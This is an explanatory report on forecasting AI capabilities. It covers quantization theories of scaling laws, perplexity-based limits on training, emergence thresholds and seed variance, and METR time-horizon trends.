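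Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. In their model, a skill appears when the amount of training data (D) multiplied by how often the skill helps (p_k) reaches a threshold (τ), so a skill that helps half as often needs twice as much data. The forecaster would have to recognise examples of the skill before any AI model had it, and estimate τ from skills that earlier models had learned.

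A real task may also need several skills. If these are far apart in the list, performance improves step by step over a wide range of scales. If the task needs only one skill, or several that are close together, performance rises abruptly.

### An artificial task with 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a task they designed to satisfy its assumptions. It consisted of 500 subtasks. Each input had 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one of the control bits was set to 1, to indicate the subtask. For each subtask, the network had to learn which three task bits mattered and determine whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The kth most common subtask appeared with frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), which corresponds to α = 0.4.

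The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Average loss fell roughly as a power law in network size, data and training time. Loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

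The experiment shows that hundreds of abrupt gains can add up to a smooth power law in ordinary training. It is weaker evidence about text, because the designers chose the frequencies and used subtasks that are all-or-nothing. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits still does no better than guessing. Many language skills probably aren't like this, since partial knowledge of grammar or geography improves some predictions.

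### Individual tokens in language models

To see whether language models behave the same way, Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. They recorded the loss of seven models on each of about 10 million tokens. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Across the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. The researchers left the largest model out of the fit because it departed from the trend.

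An exponent as small as α = 0.083 implies a very long list of skills. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 4,200 times as many skills at that exponent, compared with about six times as many at α = 0.4.

Loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics and called the first kind monogenic, meaning that predicting the token depends on one skill. Predicting the second kind, polygenic tokens, depends on many skills, which models learn at different scales and which each improve the prediction a little.

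They warn that these categories assume the hypothesis is true. What AI models learn might not be discrete at all, or larger models might learn different things from smaller ones instead of the same things and more. Even the sharp drops could be noise, since models of the same size can differ by chance and the researchers didn't have several training runs at each size. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might more simply explain the many tokens on which loss falls gradually.

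This is a serious weakness in the evidence. If a token can depend on any number of skills, the hypothesis can fit an abrupt curve, a gradual curve or anything in between. Loss curves for single tokens can then be evidence against it only if something else limits the number of skills per token.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for skills inside the smallest Pythia model. They calculated a gradient for each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly. The gradient describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on that token. Similar gradients suggest that the model uses the same internal mechanism for both predictions. The researchers grouped tokens with similar gradients, and many of the groups shared a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

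If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two values agree within that uncertainty, but this is weak evidence because the difference between them matters. An exponent of −1.24 would mean α = 0.24, and halving the remaining loss would then take 18 times as many skills, compared with 4,200 times as many under the predicted exponent. Some of the curves also did not look like clean power laws.

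### The same power law without separate skills

Other theories arrive at a power law with no skills that an AI model learns whole. One family starts from the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which it varies. Michaud and colleagues cite an argument of this kind by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. In a simple version, an AI model approximates a smooth function by dividing the space of possible inputs into about N regions and fitting a straight line or flat surface in each. In d dimensions, each region is about N^(−1/d) wide. The error within a region is proportional to the width squared, and if the loss is proportional to the squared error, it falls as

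loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

An exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions. A larger AI model is simply a finer approximation everywhere.

A second family comes from kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. These methods split what there is to learn into patterns, and a set of numbers called the spectrum determines how fast they learn each one. If the spectrum follows a power law, so can the loss. The mathematics is similar to that of the quantization theory, with a sum over patterns instead of skills, but kernel methods learn each pattern gradually.

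A small change to the quantization theory shows how hard it is to tell gradual learning from abrupt learning by total loss. Suppose an AI model learns every skill gradually, so that after training time t a share e^(−p_k t) of the k-th skill is still missing. The total loss above the floor is then proportional to the sum of p_k e^(−p_k t), which late in training falls as t^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent is the same if the model learns each skill all at once, at time 1/p_k. For α = 0.4, the gradual curve is about 0.9 times the abrupt one throughout, and a slightly different learning speed would remove that difference.

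Discrete theories also differ on what is discrete. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) describes training as a walk in which the network replaces one whole algorithm with a better one. This also gives scaling laws under suitable assumptions about the landscape of algorithms.

### Predictions that could separate the theories

The theories make different predictions for some measurements other than total loss. The table assumes that α_N = 0.083 and, for the dimension theory, that more data makes the approximation finer just as more parameters do.

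| Measurement | Skills learned whole | Skills learned gradually | Finer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for data, α_D | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| Loss on examples of one skill | Sudden drop | Gradual fall | Gradual fall |
| Losses on single examples | Two clusters, if each needs one skill | Many in between | Many in between |

The exponent for data cannot be used to tell whether skills are learned abruptly, because gradual learning of the same list of skills gives the same value. In principle it can be used to distinguish learning a list of skills from learning a finer approximation, but for language models the two predictions are too close. After a 1,000-fold increase in data, their values for the remaining loss would differ by less than 5%.

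Measured exponents vary by more than that. In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI found 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, although the quantization theory requires the data exponent to be smaller. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which estimated the loss floor separately, found about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given that parameter exponent, the theory predicts 0.25 for data. Epoch AI reanalysed the Chinchilla results in 2024 and found about 0.35 and 0.37, so it is uncertain even which exponent is larger.

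Losses on single examples are more informative. In the artificial task, the losses form two clusters because the network has either learned a subtask or not. Pythia's losses don't form two clusters. Losses near zero are the most common, and they become more common in larger models, but tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits contribute most of the average. On those tokens, the AI model gave the right token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which each token depends on one skill and every skill gives the same gain, but it doesn't rule out a version in which each token depends on many skills.

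The most direct test is to measure the loss on examples of a single skill. Wide gaps between measurements can still make a gradual change look abrupt, as they did for GPT-3. In the gradual version above, reaching 90% of a skill takes about 22 times as much training as reaching 10%. The test therefore needs several measurements between those two points, on examples that the researcher chose in advance.

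The theory also says that all AI models learn the same list in the same order. If so, a single number, n, determines their loss on every kind of text. In 2026, Ivanov calculated losses for the pretrained versions of 19 AI models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, though the correlations between individual datasets were not always as strong. We would expect strong correlations under this theory, but also under any theory in which better AI models improve at most things, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

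### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss to decide when AI developers should pause. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls for a shared measure based on perplexity, which is the loss in another form:

perplexity = e^loss.

The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

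The proposal concerns loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which an AI model learns to predict text. Developers would agree on a level of perplexity, together with other measurements, and not go past it until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki does not know what these capabilities will be and thinks that developers may not be testing for them.

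This is close to what the quantization theory implies, which is that falling loss means new skills but does not show which ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's curve. Pachocki sees this uncertainty as part of the case for a limit. If the theory is right, small changes in loss could matter a great deal, because reducing the loss above the floor by 10% takes 30% more skills when α = 0.4 and about 3.6 times as many when α = 0.083.

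Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. One objection is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, because they changed little with the choice of text.

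For most of the earlier period, loss was a poor guide to progress. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through later stages of training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the dimension theory, replied in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The main objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for good answers and successful actions. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which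 combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| AI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best AI models gain 16.6 points a year, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 represent about 16 months of progress with almost no change in loss. A limit on loss alone would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. On a smaller scale, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

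Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. So a higher loss is not good evidence that an AI model is safe, even though a low loss is good evidence that it is capable. Developers could also raise a model's loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text with a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model.

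Davidmanheim raises a further problem with comparisons between companies, which is that their AI models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total −log p of 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still have to use the same test text.

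Ivanov estimated how much of AI progress pretraining loss misses by fitting the capability score as a linear function of loss and release date for the 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models. By this estimate, loss misses 52% of progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

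If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for them. The estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining, and a limit would give them a reason to put more money and effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects this shift and considers it dangerous, because reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. The share of progress that doesn't show up in loss would then probably grow, and the past relation between loss and capability would no longer be a reliable guide.

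## Thresholds in learning and differences between training runs

Loss is a poor guide to ability across different training methods, but it may still show when an ability appears among AI models trained on the same data with the same methods. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to a certain level. This happened even with scoring rules that register small improvements, which suggests that the change was in the models and not in the scoring.

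### A tipping point in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on roughly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly, if their losses were equal.

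Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start, while scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which they rose. Two of those four, MMLU and C-Eval, consist of multiple-choice exam questions. The other two are GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its Chinese translation.

The researchers describe this pattern with a threshold η:

performance above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

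where L is the loss and f(L) rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of data, suppose that loss follows the scaling law L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss floor. The AI model then passes the threshold at

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

A forecaster who knows η can use this formula to predict which model size will reach a loss below η, but can't infer η from scores at chance. If the best AI models have a loss of 2.4, scores for abilities with thresholds of 2.3 and 1.8 have all been at chance so far.

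To check whether the scoring caused the tipping point, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. Correct-choice probability is the probability that the AI model gives to the right option, averaged over questions. In its general form, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options:

Brier score = (1/Q) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)².

Here Q is the number of questions, yᵢⱼ is 1 if option j is the right answer to question i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model assigns to that option. Lower scores are better.

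Correct-choice probability began to improve only after the loss passed the tipping point. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this did not reflect any ability to answer the questions. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than chance, and the models reached such scores only after the tipping point.

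Du and colleagues raise the same objection to the BIG-Bench result, in which Schaeffer and colleagues removed LaMDA's jumps by switching to the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. If so, uniform guessing scores 0.25 with two options and 0.16 with five. Only the largest LaMDA model then beat chance, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models was only a move towards uniform guessing.

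This is good evidence that all-or-nothing marking did not cause the tipping points on MMLU and C-Eval. The evidence is weaker for the two mathematics benchmarks, because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match, which hides early progress most when a solution has many steps.

Scores also climbed gradually after the tipping point, so it is a bend in the curve rather than a leap. The standard error of a score near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and about 1.2 on C-Eval. If the early gains were smaller than these errors, a smooth upward curve would be hard to distinguish from one with a true threshold.

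The value of 2.2 applies only to this combination of training text and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Models trained on different data can have equal losses but different abilities. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and others (2025) in which two models had the same perplexity but very different emergent abilities.

### Two clusters of training runs

Du and colleagues trained each of their three main models once, so they could not see how much the result depended on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated training hundreds of times with different random seeds. They argue that a jump can be real in each model even though the probability of learning the ability rises gradually.

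They first trained small language models from scratch on two tasks. At each model size, they used 250 seeds for counting from one number to another and 200 for adding numbers with the digits in reverse order. The counting models trained on examples of length up to 30 and were tested at length 60, and the addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at 40. To do well, a model had to learn a procedure that also worked on examples longer than those in training.

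At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of failed runs and one of successful runs. When the researchers plotted each seed's results across increasing sizes, some seeds showed a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each point on such a curve is in effect a new random draw.

In the addition task, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

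Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with a continuous measure, and the two clusters remained. They took the largest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged these values over all answers. An average over all tokens would have hidden the failures, because wrong tokens were rare.

The experiments also showed a fixed threshold at a smaller size than the jump. Addition models never succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer. (An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use.) As soon as models had this minimum capacity, a separate cluster of successful runs appeared, though most runs still failed. Success became the most common result only in larger models. A forecaster with one run per size would probably notice this later change but miss the threshold.

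In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider. The average among successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success. Someone who saw only the overall average might have concluded that wider models were worse at counting.

Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two of the open Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, except for some mixtures with the larger model, which they repeated 20 times.

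| Parameters | MMLU share of the training data | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Two clusters: near 0%, and 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around or above 25% |

For the smaller model at 10%, the runs' losses on MMLU also formed more than one cluster, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). Their ordinary training losses formed one smooth cluster, which did not reveal that the runs had split into two groups.

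The MMLU result is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning than it may seem. Guessing gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model did not give valid answers. The two clusters mainly separate models that relearned the answer format from models that did not. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights apart from the reset layers, so they may vary more or less than independent pretraining runs would.

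Larger AI models can also vary more between training runs. In a third experiment, 80 models per setting learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two grammatical rules. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

### How shifting odds can look like a threshold

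Suppose that successful runs score 80%, failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success grows with scale:

| Scale | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

The average climbs steadily, but a forecaster with one run per scale has about a 40% chance (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9) of seeing two failures followed by two successes. The switch comes one scale earlier in 17% of cases and one scale later in another 17%, so the forecaster sees a single clean jump about 74% of the time. In another 23% of cases, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

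Two failures and two successes are therefore almost no evidence of a fixed threshold. If the forecaster had predicted a threshold between scales 2 and 3, the likelihood ratio would favour it by only 2.5 to 1. If the threshold were equally likely to be in any of the five possible places (below, between or above the four scales), the ratio would favour the shifting odds in the table by 2 to 1.

Repeated runs separate the explanations much better. With a fixed threshold between scales 2 and 3, every run at scale 2 fails, so a single success there would rule out that threshold. With the odds in the table, the chance that all of k runs at scale 2 fail is 0.7^k, which drops below 5% after nine runs. At scale 1, where the chance of success is 10%, this takes 29 runs. If the chance were 1%, it would take about 300.

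Runs with different seeds should give these results near the jump:

| Measurement | Scoring artifact | Fixed threshold | Shifting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores at one scale | One cluster | One cluster | Two clusters |
| Continuous measure at one scale | One cluster | One cluster | Two clusters |
| Average of the continuous measure across scales | Smooth | Bend or jump | Gradual change |
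| Scale at which single runs jump | About the same | The same | Varies |

A scoring artifact can widen the spread of results across training runs without splitting them into two clusters. If runs with different seeds have a 0.88 to 0.92 chance of getting each token right, their all-or-nothing scores on ten-token answers range from 28% to 43%, with no gap in the middle. The benchmark needs many questions for this comparison, because results on a single question always fall into two clusters, right and wrong.

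The explanations can also be true together. Zhao and colleagues' addition models had a fixed minimum capacity, and above it the odds that a run would succeed shifted. Scoring by exact match could still have made the scores of successful runs rise more steeply.

If scale changes the odds that a training run produces a dangerous ability, one harmless AI model is weak evidence that its scale is safe. If ten developers each independently train a model at scale 1, and each model has a 10% chance of having the ability, the chance that at least one has it is 65%.

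### Abrupt changes during pretraining

Some evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended the Pythia family of language models to ten pretraining runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size had similar benchmark accuracy across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

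This counts against large random differences in average scores, but an average can hide differences on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on individual answers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, κ was only about 0.5 on the two benchmarks they highlight. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since these models are weak.

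*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined performance on individual examples, using Pythia models of the same five sizes with ten seeds each. In one example, the model is given a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, which it has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Models of the same size learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

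All-or-nothing scoring does not explain these jumps, because the probability of the right token also stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, they recovered most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence of a change inside the model than any score curve. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a claim of emergence requires evidence of internal reorganisation, not just an abrupt gain in scores.

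After early training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart, so "abrupt" means within about 0.7% of the training run. Performance on different examples of the same task also jumped at different times, so the score on a benchmark with many examples would rise more gradually. This may be why van der Wal and colleagues found such consistent averages. The tasks were elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities in larger models behave the same way.

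The composition of the training data can also create a threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports experiments with synthetic biographies mixed into a large body of web text. According to Berti and colleagues, models below a critical share of biographies memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss on held-out text. The proposed explanation is that a model's limited capacity goes to whatever reduces the loss most, so rare facts get none until the model or their share of the data is large enough.

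This threshold is harsher than the one in the theory of skills learned whole. In that theory, halving a skill's frequency only doubles the data needed, whereas in the biography experiments the training needed grew exponentially with the inverse of the biographies' share. A forecaster who doesn't know the data mixture could not locate such a threshold from model size alone.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition that did not show in the loss curve. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Across five seeds, the average length of the model's correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in the same part of training, and several other statistics changed at the same time.

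All of Hong and Hong's measures depend on sorting the output into correct and incorrect words, and a three-letter word counts as correct only if all three letters fit. Gradual improvement on single letters could therefore produce much of the same pattern, although Hong and Hong consider their measures continuous and so safe from the scoring objection. They also studied only one architecture and one small dataset, and did not examine the model's internal workings.

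### Substitutes for repeated runs at the frontier

Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large training run. *Pythia* (2023) originally trained one copy of each model because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) uses one of the larger sets of repeated runs, ten 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their starting weights. Each was trained on 210 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Du and colleagues used for their 32-billion-parameter model.

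Checkpoints take few extra resources to save and can show when an ability appeared in one run. But they all share a seed, so even a hundred of them can't show how a second run would have turned out. A harmless checkpoint also offers little assurance about the finished model from the same run because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, behaviour can change suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually.

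Measurements inside the model may give earlier warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random seed. The models learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. Each had first developed an attention head that attends to the previous token, a known precursor of this ability. The time this head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 steps in advance. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The models' weak early performance on the task itself did not predict the timing at all.

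Howe fixed the prediction rule in advance and tested it on two new settings, where 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 jumps fell within the predicted interval. The rule was less robust to changes in training. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between precursor and ability. The precursor's relative timing was more stable, at about 84% of the time to the jump.

Howe also tested for false alarms, using training data in which the precursor was useful in itself but the ability could not develop. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a rule that also required early signs of the ability gave none. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports an internal measure that changed before the model learned each hard task, in all 54 combinations of task, model size and seed. The usefulness of such a measure as a warning depends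 on how often it changes when no ability follows. Howe's method requires a known precursor for a known ability, so it would not help with a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to look for.

Forecasters could train small models repeatedly to estimate how the odds of success change with scale, then extrapolate to a large model. This takes many runs: if the true chance of success is 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten runs and 5 with eighty. The method fails if all the small models are below the minimum capacity, because every run then fails and there is no trend to extrapolate. Partial resets, like those of Zhao and colleagues, avoid this problem by starting from the large model itself, but they measure how reliably it relearns an ability it already had.

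Another option is to treat models released by different developers as repeated runs. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed two collections of open models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is what we would expect if the odds shift, but it is weak evidence against fixed thresholds because the models differ in their data and training methods. Each may have its threshold at a different size, and averaging over them would blur the jumps.

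There is less evidence on reinforcement learning, even though it now drives much of the progress in AI. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), six of eight runs reached an average score of 0.83 on a hard set of equations, while the other two stalled and mostly solved only the easiest class. The researchers compare this to the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found. But with only eight runs, the true chance that a run succeeds could be from about 35% to 97%.

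## Exponential, accelerating or levelling off

Forecasts that give a date usually plot AI models by release date instead of by compute or loss. The best-known such plot shows METR's time horizon. On a logarithmic axis, its recent points lie close to a straight line, which represents exponential growth, but they lie about as close to a curve that bends upwards and to one that will soon flatten.

### From task times to a time horizon

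Benchmark scores have no obvious meaning outside the benchmark, so Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed expressing ability in human working time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions as the AI models. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

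Each AI model then attempts the tasks, normally six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the chance of success on a task with human time t, and α and β are constants that METR estimates separately for each AI model. The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 when p is 50%. The 50% time horizon is therefore

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

At 80% success the log-odds are about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is shorter.

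AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR's 80% horizon for the same model was about 42 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.5, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.6. The chance of success falls from 50% on tasks of nearly five hours to about 38% on tasks of nearly ten hours.

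The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI model works on a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also warns against reading the 50% success rate as a coin toss on every task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

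Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If repeated runs of a task were independent given task length, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running the same tasks more often therefore adds little information, and a more precise estimate of the horizon requires more tasks.

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the AI model's release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is the number of months the horizon takes to double along this line. METR estimates the individual horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

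### The trend up to November 2026

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimates of recent growth rose. *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at tenfold a year but predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

That January, the longest horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast at the time what it would be by the end of 2026, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

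The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the human completion times for long tasks were more often guesses. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks that require judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the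 horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

A work week is about 40 hours, so the outcome was close to the top of Cotra's range with over a month of the year left. A doubling time of 3.6 months is again tenfold growth a year. The longer tasks matter as much as the new figure, because with the old tasks it would have been hard to tell an AI model that had stopped improving at 20 hours from one that could already do every task.

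This advantage will not last long if the trend continues. After another year at this pace, the horizon would be about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Timing four people on one task of that length would take 1,600 hours of skilled work, and fitting the curve requires many such tasks.

### Four shapes through the same results

Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using AI models released up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The analysis gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

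Moss then tried four formulas for how ability changes with release date x. Because difficulty follows the logarithm of time, a linear rise in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length and, for the 125-year horizon, the 95% credible interval.

| Shape | Ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bx | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
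| Power law | a + bx^k | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | a + bx + cx² | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic dates for 125 years are more than two and a half years apart. Moss points out that the intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

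Moss seems to count clock hours, about 730 to a month. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the linear fit would get from a few hours to a working month of 167 hours before September 2028. Counting 125 years as working years of 2,000 hours each would make the linear date about nine months earlier.

Moss estimated how well each shape would predict results left out of the fit, and reasonably treats the four fits as about equally good. Their scores, which are sums of logarithms of probabilities, differed by at most about 6 points. Taken literally, 6 points would favour the best shape over the worst by about 400 to 1, but the scores probably count much of the same evidence more than once, because repeated runs on a task mostly agree and all the tasks an AI model attempts are used to estimate a single point on the trend.

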